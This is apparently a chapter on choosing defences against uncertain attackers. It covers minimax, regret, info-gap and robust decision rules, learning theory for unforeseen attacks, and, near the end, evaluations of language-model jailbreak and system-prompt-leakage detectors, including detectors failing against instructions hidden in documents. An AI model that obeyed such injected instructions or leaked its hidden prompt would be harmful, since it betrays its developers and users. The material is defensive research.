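Each figure assumes that the attacker does the most damage their strength allows. The heavy defence cuts a medium attacker's damage from 39 to 5, but a strong attacker's only from 99 to 95. Isolation limits even a strong attacker to 10. The light defence is best against the weak attacker, the heavy one against the medium attacker and isolation against the strong one, so the company has to decide how much weight to give each attacker.

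### Minimax

Under the minimax rule, the company looks up the largest loss in each row and chooses the defence for which that loss is smallest. The largest losses are 100, 105 and 60, so the company isolates the asset. In symbols, if L(d, a) is the loss when defence d meets attacker a, the company chooses d to minimise:

max of L(d, a) over all attackers a

*The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) traces the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published it in 1945. Writers who count rewards instead of losses call it "maximin". The rule is attractive because it guarantees a maximum loss without needing probabilities. If the table is right, a company that chooses isolation cannot lose more than 60.

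To show how cautious minimax is, Sniedovich imagines that you may open one of four envelopes. One holds either $201 or $202. Another holds either $2 or one of five amounts ranging from about $100,000 to $500 million. Under minimax, you would choose the first of these, because its worst case is better.

That choice makes sense if whoever filled the envelopes wanted you to get as little as possible. Wald's rule treats the world as that kind of opponent, and its critics object that it isn't one. The objection has some force even when there is a real attacker, because nobody chooses the attacker's strength in order to hurt the company. The attacker does choose the most damaging action, but the table already allows for that. Even if only one attacker in a million were strong, a company using minimax would still choose isolation, which costs 39 more than the heavy defence if the attacker is weak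 and 35 more if the attacker is medium. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost more than 60 might accept that extra cost, but one that could survive the loss of the asset probably would not.

The answer also depends on which attackers are on the list. Without the strong attacker, the largest losses are 40, 15 and 50, and the company should buy the heavy defence. Sniedovich quotes Rustem and Howe, who warn that minimax becomes too pessimistic as people add scenarios and advise choosing scenarios "with care, among genuinely likely values". The advice is sensible, but deciding which attackers are genuinely likely is a judgment about probability, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

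### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested comparing each loss with the smallest loss possible in the same circumstances. The difference is the regret. Against a strong attacker, for example, the smallest possible loss is 60, so a company that loses 100 with the light defence has a regret of 40. Under minimax regret, the company chooses the defence whose largest regret is smallest.

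| Defence | Regret, weak attacker | Regret, medium attacker | Regret, strong attacker | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Heavy | 8 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Isolation | 47 | 35 | 0 | 47 |

The company should now buy the light defence, even though it may lose 100. Regret counts wasted spending as well as damage, so isolation does badly. A company that isolates the asset and then faces a weak attacker loses 50 when it could have lost 3.

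Now suppose the company's lawyers forbid isolation. The company was not going to isolate the asset anyway, but the ban changes which defence it should choose under minimax regret. The lowest available loss against a strong attacker rises from 60 to 100, so the light defence's regrets become 0, 25 and 0, the heavy defence's become 8, 0 and 5, and the company should switch from light to heavy. Ruling out an unused option cannot change the choice under minimax or expected loss, because the losses from the other options stay the same.

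Critics of minimax regret argue that an option nobody will take should not affect the choice among the others. An executive who expects to explain the decision to a board might disagree, since the board will ask what else the company could have done. But letting unused options affect the choice makes the rule easy to manipulate. A firm that sells the light defence would gain by persuading the company to consider isolation, even if the company would never use it.

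Zhang and Malacaria (2025) used minimax regret to choose cybersecurity controls when the defender is unsure how well each control works, and compared it with a less familiar rule that minimises a product of risks. In their simulations, the product rule was more robust to errors in the estimates. They studied uncertainty about the controls rather than about who would attack, so the result does not show which rule suits an unknown attacker.

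### How much do the probabilities matter?

If the company guesses that the attacker is weak with probability 0.5, medium with probability 0.4 and strong with probability 0.1, the expected loss is 27.5 for the light defence, 22 for the heavy one and 51 for isolation, so the heavy defence is best. Minimax, minimax regret and expected loss have led to three different choices from the same table.

A company with no idea of the probabilities might treat all three attackers as equally likely, a principle that Sniedovich traces to Laplace. The heavy defence is again the best, with an expected loss of 43.7, compared with 47.7 for light and 53.3 for isolation. But if an analyst splits "strong attacker" into foreign intelligence agencies and the best criminal gangs, each with the same losses as before, there are four attackers, each with a probability of one in four. The expected losses become 60.75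 for heavy, 59 for light and 55 for isolation, so isolation is now the best. The choice has changed even though the company has learned nothing new about its attackers. Minimax and minimax regret don't have this weakness, because duplicating a column changes neither the largest loss nor the largest regret.

It is often more useful to ask how wrong the guess could be before the decision changed. Let s be the chance that the attacker is strong, and keep weak and medium attackers in the ratio 5 to 4. The expected losses are:

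light: 19.4 + 80.6s

heavy: 12.8 + 92.2s

isolation: 50 + 10s

The heavy defence is best until s reaches about 0.45, and isolation is best above that. The company therefore only has to judge whether the chance of a strong attacker is above or below about 45%, which is much easier than estimating it precisely. A 5% chance and a 30% chance, for example, both favour the heavy defence.

The light defence, which minimax regret favoured, is not best for any value of s. It would be best if strong attackers were very rare and weak ones were more than about three times as common as medium ones. So the 45% threshold depends on the 5 to 4 ratio, and a company that doubts the ratio should vary it too.

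### The largest expected loss over a range

The company might refuse to give a single figure for s but be confident that it is no higher than 30%. The probabilities it can't rule out then form an uncertainty set. One rule for this case is to find the largest expected loss that each defence could have for any probabilities in the set, and choose the defence for which this is smallest. If C is the set and P is one assignment of probabilities in it, the company chooses d to minimise:

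max of E[ L(d, a) ] over all P in C

The expected loss rises with s for all three defences, so the largest value is always at the top of the range.

| Possible chance of a strong attacker | Light | Heavy | Isolation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 27.5 | 22 | 51 | Heavy |
| 0 to 30% | 43.6 | 40.4 | 53 | Heavy |
| 0 to 50% | 59.7 | 58.9 | 55 | Isolation |
| 0 to 100% | 100 | 105 | 60 | Isolation |

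The rule is the same as minimising expected loss when the company has a single figure for s, and it gives the same answer as minimax when s could be anything. Between these extremes, the company can base its level of caution on how little it knows about s.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) grounds the rule in people's preferences, starting from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown proportion. You win $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability can explain this. If you think black has less than a 50% chance in urn B, then red has more than 50%, and you should prefer betting on red there to betting on urn A.

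Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people have too little information about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If urn B might hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of $30, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy five conditions will choose as if following this rule with some set of probabilities. Three are standard, for example that preferences are consistent and change smoothly. Another, uncertainty aversion, is that if you are indifferent between two bets, you must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, tossing a coin to choose between black and red in urn B removes the uncertainty about your chance of winning, which is exactly 50% whatever is in the urn.

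The remaining condition weakens an older one called independence, which says that if you are indifferent between two bets, you must stay indifferent when each is mixed with the same third bet. If the bets on black and red in urn B are each mixed equally with the bet on red, the first mixture is the coin toss, with its sure 50% chance, and the second is still the bet on red. Someone who is indifferent between black and red but values the coin toss more therefore violates independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the third bet has the same value in every case, so it can't offset the risk in either of the others.

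A critic can reject uncertainty aversion. If black and red in urn B are equally likely as far as anyone knows, a bet on either wins half the time on average, and paying extra to bet on urn A or toss a coin gains nothing. Even someone who accepts all five conditions gets limited help with choosing a defence, because the theorem shows only that a person with such preferences acts on some set of probabilities, not which set the evidence supports. The company's choice between spending 10 and 50 depends on whether the range ends at 40% or 50%.

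The rule also ignores most of the probability range. If the chance of a strong attacker is between 0 and 50%, the rule selects isolation. Its largest advantage over the heavy defence is an expected loss 3.9 lower, when the chance is 50%. If the chance is zero, isolation's expected loss is 37.2 higher. Minimax regret, applied to the expected losses over the same range, would select the heavy defence because its largest regret is only 3.9.

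This is the robust optimisation that Brown and Cox recommend for terrorism. In their example of two attack plans, it means splitting the budget, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000. They also argue that for many uncertainty sets the calculation is easier than finding the best expected result. Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, this is a reason to use the rule once someone has decided what the set includes, but it does not help with that decision.

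### When no defence affects the worst case

A cautious analyst may want to add another attacker to the company's table, one who destroys the whole asset whatever the company does. The asset is worth 100, so the total losses against this attacker are 101 with the light defence, 110 with the heavy one and 150 with isolation.

These are now the largest losses in each row. The smallest is 101, so the minimax choice is now the light defence, which costs 1. Before the analyst added the extreme attacker as a precaution, the minimax choice was isolation, which costs 50. The company ends up with the cheapest defence on the list, even though the other three attackers are as dangerous as before and isolation would still save it 40 if the strong attacker came.

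If a new attacker would cause the same damage under every defence, the worst cases differ only in the price of the defence, so the cheapest defence has the best worst case. This holds however unlikely the attacker is, because minimax ignores likelihood.

This can happen even if the damage is not equal under the two defences. Suppose isolation would reduce the new attacker's damage from 100 to 60. The company would still lose 110 in total with isolation, compared with 101 with the light defence, so the light defence would still be the minimax choice. Isolation would become the minimax choice again only if it reduced the damage to less than 51.

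The other rules are less sensitive to the new attacker. It adds regrets of 0, 9 and 49, which raises isolation's largest regret from 47 to 49, but the light defence still has the smallest maximum regret. Under expected loss, if the other three attackers' probabilities stay in the ratio 5 to 4 to 1, the heavy defence remains best until the all-powerful attacker's probability reaches about 38%. An uncertainty set that limits this probability to, say, 5% would therefore also leave the company's choice unchanged.

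A company using minimax can leave this attacker out when comparing defences, because none of the options would make a difference, and report the remaining danger separately. Leaving the attacker out doesn't mean the attack is impossible or unlikely. If someone later thinks of an option that would make a difference, such as keeping a spare copy of the asset somewhere else, the attacker belongs in the table again.

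### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a method that starts from the loss the defender can tolerate. Info-gap theory, as Ben-Haim (2010) explains it, is for situations in which nobody knows how wrong their best estimate might be. The defender makes an estimate anyway, sets a limit on the acceptable loss, and asks how far the truth could be from the estimate before the loss exceeded the limit. That distance is the defence's robustness:

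robustness of d = the largest α for which the loss stays within the limit whenever the truth is within α of the estimate

The defender then chooses the most robust defence. Suppose the company estimates a 10% chance of a strong attacker and can tolerate an expected loss of 40. The heavy defence stays within this limit as long as the chance is below about 30%, so its robustness is 20 percentage points. The light defence stays within it up to about 26%, for a robustness of 16 points. Isolation is never acceptable because it costs 50 upfront, so the company should choose the heavy defence.

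If the company could tolerate a loss of 60, it should choose isolation, which would be acceptable whatever the chance of a strong attacker. The heavy defence would be unacceptable if that chance rose above about 51%. The choice therefore depends heavily on the limit, which is reasonable for a company whose losses cannot exceed a fixed reserve. A critic could deny that most organisations have such a limit, since a company that can survive a loss of 40 can usually survive 41.

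Ben-Haim also proposes a measure called "opportuneness", which is how wrong the estimate would have to be before an unexpectedly good result became possible. With the heavy defence, the expected loss would fall to 15 if the chance of a strong attacker were about 2%. The other two defences could not bring it that low, whatever the chance of a strong attacker.

Ben-Haim and Sniedovich disagree sharply about whether info-gap is new. Sniedovich proves that it is a special case of Wald's rule. In the corresponding game, the company names a defence and a distance α, and nature then picks the worst truth within that distance. The company scores α if the loss stays within the limit, and zero if it doesn't. The company's best move is to name the most robust defence, so info-gap's recommendation is the minimax solution to this game.

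Ben-Haim replies that the two methods can lead to different choices, and the company's table provides an example. Suppose the company thinks the chance of a strong attacker could be as high as 60% and can tolerate a loss of 40. The largest expected losses over that range are about 68 for the light and heavy defences and 56 for isolation, so the minimax choice is isolation. But isolation never keeps the loss down to 40, so the info-gap choice is the heavy defence, which does when the chance of a strong attacker is below 30%.

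Ben-Haim and Sniedovich are both right about the mathematics. Ben-Haim compares info-gap with a minimax rule that scores the loss, while Sniedovich's game scores the distance α. Ben-Haim concedes that an observer could explain any info-gap choice as minimax by assuming that the defender believed in a suitable range, but he adds that defenders can't adjust their beliefs to make the answer acceptable. Sniedovich's *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap’s Robustness Model* (2008) had already objected to comparisons with the wrong minimax model. The dispute matters for info-gap's claim to be radically different from earlier theories, but not much for anyone deciding whether to use it.

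Sniedovich's other, more important criticism is that the calculation examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate, which is probably poor when uncertainty is severe. With a limit of 40, info-gap leads to the heavy defence whether the highest possible chance of a strong attacker is 35% or 100%. If the chance were actually 90%, the expected loss would be 96 with the heavy defence and 59 with isolation, but the calculation would not have shown the company this. The later paper *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* equates info-gap's robustness with an older measure, the "radius of stability", and concludes that a local measure of this kind cannot deal with severe uncertainty.

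Sniedovich also gives an example in which the estimate determines the answer. An investor divides money between two securities and wants a return of at least 10. If the best estimates of their values are 16 and 14, the info-gap solution is to put 60% in the first. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the solution is 50%. Sniedovich asks why, under severe uncertainty, anyone should trust one pair of guesses over the other.

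Ben-Haim replies that info-gap isn't local, because the distance α can grow without limit, and that there is usually no known worst case to analyse. He adds that the method doesn't assume the estimate is correct, since it measures how wrong the estimate can be before the defence fails. This describes the method fairly but doesn't fully answer the objection. The calculation stops at the first distance where the defence fails, so it doesn't cover what happens at larger distances. And "safe even if the estimate is wrong by 20 points" is reassuring only if the company has some reason to think its error is smaller than that, which it doesn't if it made up the 10%.

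The objection has less force in the company's case than in the investor's, because only one number is uncertain and a higher number is always worse. The heavy defence meets the limit of 40 as long as that number is no higher than 30%, and the light defence only up to 26%, so the ranking would be the same if the estimate were 5% or 20%. Whatever the true probabilities are, the heavy defence is at least as likely as the light one to keep the expected loss acceptable. Ben-Haim's "proxy theorems" give conditions under which greater robustness also means a greater chance of success, though that chance might still be very small. Ben-Haim (2012) presents this as a reason a decision made without probabilities can still be a good bet.

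The conditions are harder to meet when several things are uncertain at once. If the company were unsure of both the chance of a strong attacker and the damage such an attacker would do, it would have to decide how many points of probability count as the same distance as one unit of damage. A different choice could change which defence is most robust.

### Robust Decision Making

Minimax, regret and info-gap all rank a fixed list of defences. Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, instead uses computers to find out when a plan would fail, so that people can improve it. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes testing strategies against a vast number of plausible futures without trying to predict which will happen. Analysts then look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common, and what would help it succeed in more of them. RAND's *Making Good Decisions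 Without Predictions* recommends the method for "deep uncertainty", when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or which model connects actions to results.

The company could start with the heavy defence and count it as a failure if the expected loss is above 40. A computer would then try many combinations of probabilities for the three attackers. The heavy defence would fail when the chance of a strong attacker is above roughly 30%. The balance between weak and medium attackers hardly changes this threshold, which is 31% if all the other attackers are weak and 28% if they are all medium. Unlike the heavy defence, the light defence can fail even when strong attackers are rare, if medium ones are common enough.

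The company now knows that it should watch for signs of strong attackers and needn't spend much effort on telling weak ones from medium ones. It could also improve its plan by buying the heavy defence and isolating the asset only if it sees signs of a strong attacker. Suppose it gets a warning in time for 80% of strong attackers and never has a false alarm. With a warning, it loses 70 (10 for the heavy defence, 50 for isolation and 10 in damage). Without one, it loses 105, so its average loss against a strong attacker is 77. This plan beats immediate isolation until the chance of a strong attacker reaches about 69%, compared with 45% for the heavy defence alone. Its largest regret is 17, less than half that of any defence in the original table.

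False alarms shrink the advantage. If a fifth of weak and medium attackers also trigger isolation, the plan beats immediate isolation only when strong attackers make up less than 62% of the total. If they make up less than about a quarter, the company would do better with the heavy defence and no alarm. An analyst would therefore test the quality of the warning next.

*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied Robust Decision Making to the mix of munitions that a military should buy, which depends on the wars it will fight, and emphasised plans that can change over time. Such an analysis aims for conclusions like that of a RAND brief on terrorism insurance, *Evaluating Alternatives for Renewing TRIA in an Uncertain World* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2008). The brief found that the American law of the time worked well for conventional attacks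 but did not deal effectively with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological ones. Legislators could use this finding to decide which part of the law to repair, even if they disagreed about how likely each kind of attack was.

The share of simulated futures in which a plan fails depends on the range of probabilities the analyst chose, so it is not evidence about real attackers or a measure of the plan's chance of failing. If the simulation varies the chance of a strong attacker evenly from 0 to 100%, with weak and medium attackers in the ratio 5 to 4, the heavy defence fails in about 70% of runs. If the range is only 0 to 40%, it fails in 26%.

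The analysis can show that one plan fails when strong attackers are common and that another wastes money when they are rare, but it contains no rule for choosing between them, so somebody still has to decide. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, regards this as a strength, because experts, officials and the public can discuss the options together and consider more than one model. A critic would object that discussion doesn't reliably lead to a good choice, since people who already favour isolation may look at the same results and decide that the futures in which it does well are the important ones.

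The results also depend on which attackers the analysts think of. Suppose an employee who works with the asset could do 60 in damage under any of the three original defences, since isolation from the network doesn't stop someone who is already in the room. The losses would be 61, 70 and 110. The largest losses for the light and heavy defences stay the same, because a strong attacker would do more damage than the employee against either. Isolation's largest loss rises from 60 to 110, so minimax switches to the light defence, with a largest loss of 100. Varying the three original probabilities could not produce this result, because the employee is not one of the three attackers.

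## Learning to withstand attacks that were not specified in advance

In the previous section, leaving one employee out of the table changed the minimax choice, and a designer can always overlook someone. Designers of learning systems can avoid listing in advance every change an attacker could make by letting the system learn from attacks as people or programs find them. The guarantees they can give then depend on who finds the attacks and when.

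The perturbation set, written A(x) in the earlier formula for adversarial risk, contains the changes that an attacker may make to each input. Designers often choose a small change per pixel because it is easy to write down, but they care about something vaguer, such as every change that a person would not notice. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) ask what a system can learn when its training procedure contains no description of the set.

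### Three sources of attacks

Learning to withstand unspecified attacks can be studied under three kinds of access to the attacker. In the first, the designer submits a model and a labelled example to a perfect attack finder, which either returns a permitted change that makes the model err or correctly confirms that there is none. In the second, the attack finder is imperfect and sometimes misses attacks that exist, like the programs testers use in practice. In the third, the system faces a live attacker who knows its current state, but every successful attack is revealed along with the right answer, so the system can learn from it.

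Two measures of complexity determine what is possible, and a vending machine that sorts coins by weight can illustrate both. Genuine coins weigh 8 grams and fakes weigh 6. The machine accepts any coin at or above a cutoff weight and rejects lighter ones, so each cutoff is a candidate rule. Mathematicians call such rules thresholds on a line.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule accepts a coin as genuine if it weighs at least some cutoff. These rules can label a single coin either genuine or fake, but given two coins of different weights, no rule accepts the lighter one and rejects the heavier, so the VC dimension is 1. When the VC dimension is low, a modest number of random examples is enough to find a rule that works well on similar inputs, as long as nobody tampers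 with those inputs.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on even the best learner. The learner labels inputs one at a time and is told the right answer after each. The opponent chooses the inputs and the answers, but the answers must always fit at least one candidate rule. Suppose each rule labels objects by whether their weight is above a certain cutoff. With 1,024 possible cutoffs, the Littlestone dimension is 10, because a learner who always picks the middle of the remaining cutoffs eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. If the cutoff can be any real number, there is always another possible cutoff between two weights, so the opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever. Thresholds on a line therefore have an infinite Littlestone dimension, even though their VC dimension is 1.

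### Why a near miss is not good enough

Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner with a perfect attack finder can reach low adversarial risk for every possible set of changes if and only if the candidate rules are learnable online, meaning that their Littlestone dimension is finite.

Online learnability is enough because the learner can follow a simple procedure. It asks the attack finder to attack the current rule on each training example in turn. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner updates the rule using the altered example and its correct label. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. Each update follows a mistake, so the number of updates cannot exceed the Littlestone dimension. This proof assumes that at least one candidate rule withstands every permitted change. Without that assumption, a related procedure still guarantees an adversarial risk at most about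 twice the lowest that any candidate rule can achieve.

The coin example shows why the guarantee fails for thresholds. Any cutoff between 6 and 8 grams perfectly sorts coins that nobody has tampered with. Suppose a saboteur can shave genuine coins to any weight down to some value t, and can load fakes to any weight below t. A cutoff below t lets loaded fakes through, and a cutoff above t rejects shaved genuine coins, so only a cutoff of exactly t withstands both attacks. If half of all coins are fake, every other cutoff has an adversarial risk of 50%, even one that is off by a billionth of a gram. The designer does not know t, and a successful attack may reveal little more than whether t is higher or lower than the current cutoff. Because t has infinitely many possible values, no fixed number of attacks is enough to find it.

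A designer who knew t would use it. In earlier work, the same three researchers had shown that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the learner knows the set of changes, so the designer's ignorance of that set makes the problem unsolvable for thresholds.

This result assumes the worst possible set of changes. If saboteurs can alter a coin by at most half a gram, a cutoff of 7 grams defeats them all. Real scales also have limited precision. If the machine weighs to the nearest millionth of a gram, there are two million cutoffs between 6 and 8 grams, and a careful learner makes at most 20 mistakes. Limited precision helps much less with a large model. A model with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so counting them only guarantees at most 32 million mistakes.

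Although the training procedure can work without a description of the attacker, whoever builds the perfect attack finder needs one. Montasser and colleagues point out that the builder must program the set of changes into the finder, and that even for simple sets a perfect finder is generally impractical to compute.

### When the attacker changes after training

With an imperfect attack finder, the designer can attack one version of the system after another and release the first that survives enough attacks in a row. The coin machine with 1,024 possible cutoffs needs at most 11 versions. If one of them survives attacks on 540 randomly chosen coins in a row, the designer can be 95% confident that this attack finder will succeed less than 1% of the time. This takes fewer than 6,000 attacks in total. But the guarantee limits only the measured risk for that attack finder. A better one may succeed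 far more often, and so may the same attacker after studying the released version.

A learner that keeps learning while under attack can do better, because the total number of successful attacks never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, even if the attacker keeps changing methods. For the machine with 1,024 cutoffs, the limit is 10. No learner can improve on this much, since for any learner there is a set of changes and an attacker who succeeds about five times.

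| Source of attacks | What the guarantee covers | If the attacker changes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect attack finder | Every permitted change | Holds if the new attacks use only permitted changes |
| Imperfect attack finder | One attack program | No guarantee |
| Live attacker | The total number of successes | Holds if every success comes to light |

The last guarantee comes closest to what a defender facing an uncertain attacker would want, but it limits only the number of successful attacks, not the harm they do. One theft of a hospital's records may do far more harm than ten counterfeit coins. The guarantee also requires the defender to notice every successful attack and learn the correct answer, which a spy copying files will try to prevent. Finally, it assumes that some candidate rule withstands everything the attacker does. Montasser and colleagues leave open the case where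 no rule is perfect.

### Letting the system refuse

An attacker may be able to make large changes to an input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions spammers who get explicit pictures past filters by covering part of the image with a large coloured rectangle. The paper allows the attacker to submit any inputs, chosen with full knowledge of the training data, the model and the algorithm.

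No system can guarantee correct answers to every input an attacker might submit. Some inputs will be unlike anything in its training data, and an attacker who finds one that causes an error can submit it repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the system refuse to answer some inputs, and give it a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before it decides which to refuse. This could work for a site that reviews the day's images every night, but not for a car that has to brake immediately.

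Their algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for a rival rule that agrees with the classifier on all the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the new batch, and refuses the inputs on which the two disagree. It repeats this until no rival disagrees with the classifier on more than a small share of the inputs it still accepts. The classifier can then be wrong on only a small share of the accepted inputs, because the true rule is itself a possible rival and the search would otherwise have continued. The algorithm never refuses a training example, so it will probably refuse few untampered new inputs.

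With n training examples, n new inputs and a VC dimension of d, two quantities are each at most the following, with probability 1 − δ:

√((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

The two quantities are the share of the batch that the system accepts and gets wrong, and the share of the original inputs, before any tampering, that it would refuse. For d = 1 and δ = 5%, the limit is 5.4% with 10,000 examples and 0.65% with a million.

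Only the VC dimension appears in the formula, so the guarantee covers thresholds on a line, where the perfect attack finder was not enough. If many coins of around 7 grams arrive, the coin machine can set them aside for a person to examine. It doesn't need to find t, because it no longer has to classify every coin.

However, an attacker can force refusals. The system may refuse as many inputs as it would have refused without the attack, plus all those the attacker altered. If a coin-checking machine would normally refuse 5% of coins and an attacker shaves 40% of them, it may refuse up to 45%. That is acceptable if the only danger is accepting a fake, but an attacker who wants the machine out of service has succeeded. The guarantee therefore suits defenders who lose much more from a wrong answer than from no answer, and who have people to handle the refusals.

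The theorem also assumes that the right answers follow the same rule in training and in use, and that this rule is among the candidates. If even the best candidate is wrong 2% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and unnecessary refusals both stay below 5%.

In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters. An adversary found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each differing in a single pixel. SelectiveNet, an existing system that selects which inputs to refuse without using the new batch, had an error rate of only 0.8% when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters, but it failed on the copies. A simple version of the new method, which learns to tell the new batch from the training data, kept both errors and unnecessary refusals low. Thousands of near-identical images are easy to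 detect as a group, so the experiment illustrates the idea but is a weak test of it.

### Designing for one attacker and assessing another

A designer who has prepared a system for one attacker may want to know how it would fare against a different one. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* shows how to bound this risk using only the training data. In its main example, a model predicts a range for some quantity and fails if an attacker can push a data point outside that range. The designer fits the model using a few sample attacker actions, then chooses any set of actions to assess. The bound is valid for that set even if the designer ignored attackers when fitting the model.

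In an artificial example with 500 data points, three designs faced the same assessed attacker. The "points counted" are the failures and borderline points that the method uses to calculate its limits on risk. These limits hold with at least 99.99% confidence.

| Attacker that the design allowed for | Half-width of the predicted range | Points counted | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
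| The assessed attacker | 0.426 | 7 | 0 to 5.5% |
| One 1.5 times as strong | 0.460 | 4 | At most 4.4% |

Making the range 13% wider halved the upper limit on risk. The designer can also keep one model fixed, repeat the calculation for increasingly strong attackers, and look for a strength at which the risk jumps. Checking 50 strengths at 99.99% confidence each gives at least 99.5% confidence that all 50 results hold.

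The paper also applies the method to flights of a remotely piloted NASA model aircraft during stalls. The training data came from 12 flights, and differences between flights took the place of an attacker. Allowing for those differences reduced the upper limit on adversarial risk from 12% to 2.9% but made the range 18% wider. Rough estimates from four other flights fell within the calculated limits, at 7.6% for the design that ignored the differences and 1.4% for the one that allowed for them.

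The defender still has to state what the attacker being assessed can do to each data point. For the aircraft, the researchers could study how much flights differ, but a human attacker has no reason to provide a representative sample of future attacks. The method also requires a kind of optimisation that rules out ordinary neural networks. But a designer who learns of a new kind of attack can calculate the risk from it immediately, without new data or retraining.

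### Image classifiers and unforeseen attacks

No comparable bound exists for a neural network facing an attack that nobody has described, so researchers have relied on experiments. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 image classifiers against eight types of attack, including artificial fog and snow designed to cause errors. They scored each model's accuracy against an attack relative to that of models trained on that attack, which would score about 100. The table shows results for models trained against small changes to every pixel. The unforeseen score is the average over six other attacks.

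| Largest change per pixel in training | Score against the same type of attack | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks in training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some training against attacks also helped against unforeseen ones. But as the size of the attack's changes in training grew from 4 to 32, the score against the attack used in training rose by 16 points, while the score against unforeseen attacks fell by more than 10. A tester who used only the familiar attack would therefore have chosen a model that did worse against unforeseen ones. Adding a second type of attack to the training raised the best unforeseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9 and took twice as much computation.

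In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) define an unforeseen attacker as one who can make every change used in training and others too. They prove that the resulting increase in risk is limited by how far the attacker can shift the model's internal representation of an image. The designer can't measure that shift for an unknown attack, so their method penalises large shifts under the known attack, hoping to reduce them under others as well. The table shows accuracy on a standard set of small photographs for models trained against changes of limited total size.

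| What the attacker may do | Ordinary adversarial training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| The attack used in training | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| That, or recolour the image | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| That, or make changes of twice the size | 34.7% | 40.7% |
| That, or warp the image slightly | 0.8% | 34.4% |
| Any of these, or small changes to every pixel | 0.3% | 11.8% |

Protection carried over almost perfectly to recolouring but not at all to warping. A designer could not have predicted this difference from the first two rows. The penalty helped greatly, but the model was still wrong 88% of the time against an attacker who could choose among all the methods. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be very loose, and that it depends on a link between known and unknown attacks that may not exist for neural networks.

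Three years later, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, set a less ambitious goal. After someone discovers a new attack, the defender accepts a higher risk for a fixed grace period, but must bring the risk from all known attacks back under a stricter limit by the end of it. Retraining from scratch takes too long, but quick retraining on the new attack alone makes a model lose some of its resistance to old ones. Penalizing how far attacks can shift the model's output reduced this problem and raised accuracy by 5.48% when the attacker could choose the best of three attack types for each image. The approach resembles learning from a live attacker, but without a limit on the number of successful attacks. An attacker can also exploit the grace period, especially if the defender learns of the attack long after its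 first use.

### Language models and unfamiliar prompts

Recent tests on language models look much more encouraging. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, rejected 96.6% of attacks after training on three families of harmful prompts. It rejected 96.4% when trained only on plainly worded harmful requests without jailbreaks, 98.3% when trained only on human-written jailbreaks, and 97.2% when trained only on machine-optimised ones. *AutoRAS* (2026), which designs teams of AI agents to resist attack, scored only slightly lower against two stronger, unfamiliar attacks. Its score fell from 82.4 to 81.2 and 81.7 on one benchmark, and from 88.8 to 86.3 and 85.0 on another.

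*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) concerns prompts that trick a model into revealing its developer's hidden instructions. In each round, the researchers trained their detector on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks and raised no false alarms.

These figures do not show that language models avoid the problem that image classifiers had. An average can hide a weak point that an attacker will look for. A defence that stops every attack in nine families and only 60% in a tenth averages 96% across the families, but an attacker who knows about the tenth can succeed 40% of the time. Attacks from a family left out of training are also not necessarily tailored to the defence, unlike those that Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the defences they re-tested.

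The source of the test prompts also matters. In the leakage experiment, the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize that collection. It could then flag any unfamiliar attack correctly and still raise many false alarms for another company's customers. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) recommends a stricter test for malicious-prompt classifiers, in which one whole dataset at a time is left out of training and used for testing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites a study that compared this test with ordinary ones. The study found that ordinary tests overstated detectors' performance by several points, that many of the features detectors relied on were quirks of particular datasets, and that several detectors already in use failed against instructions hidden in documents.

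## Guarantees against attackers with unlimited computing power

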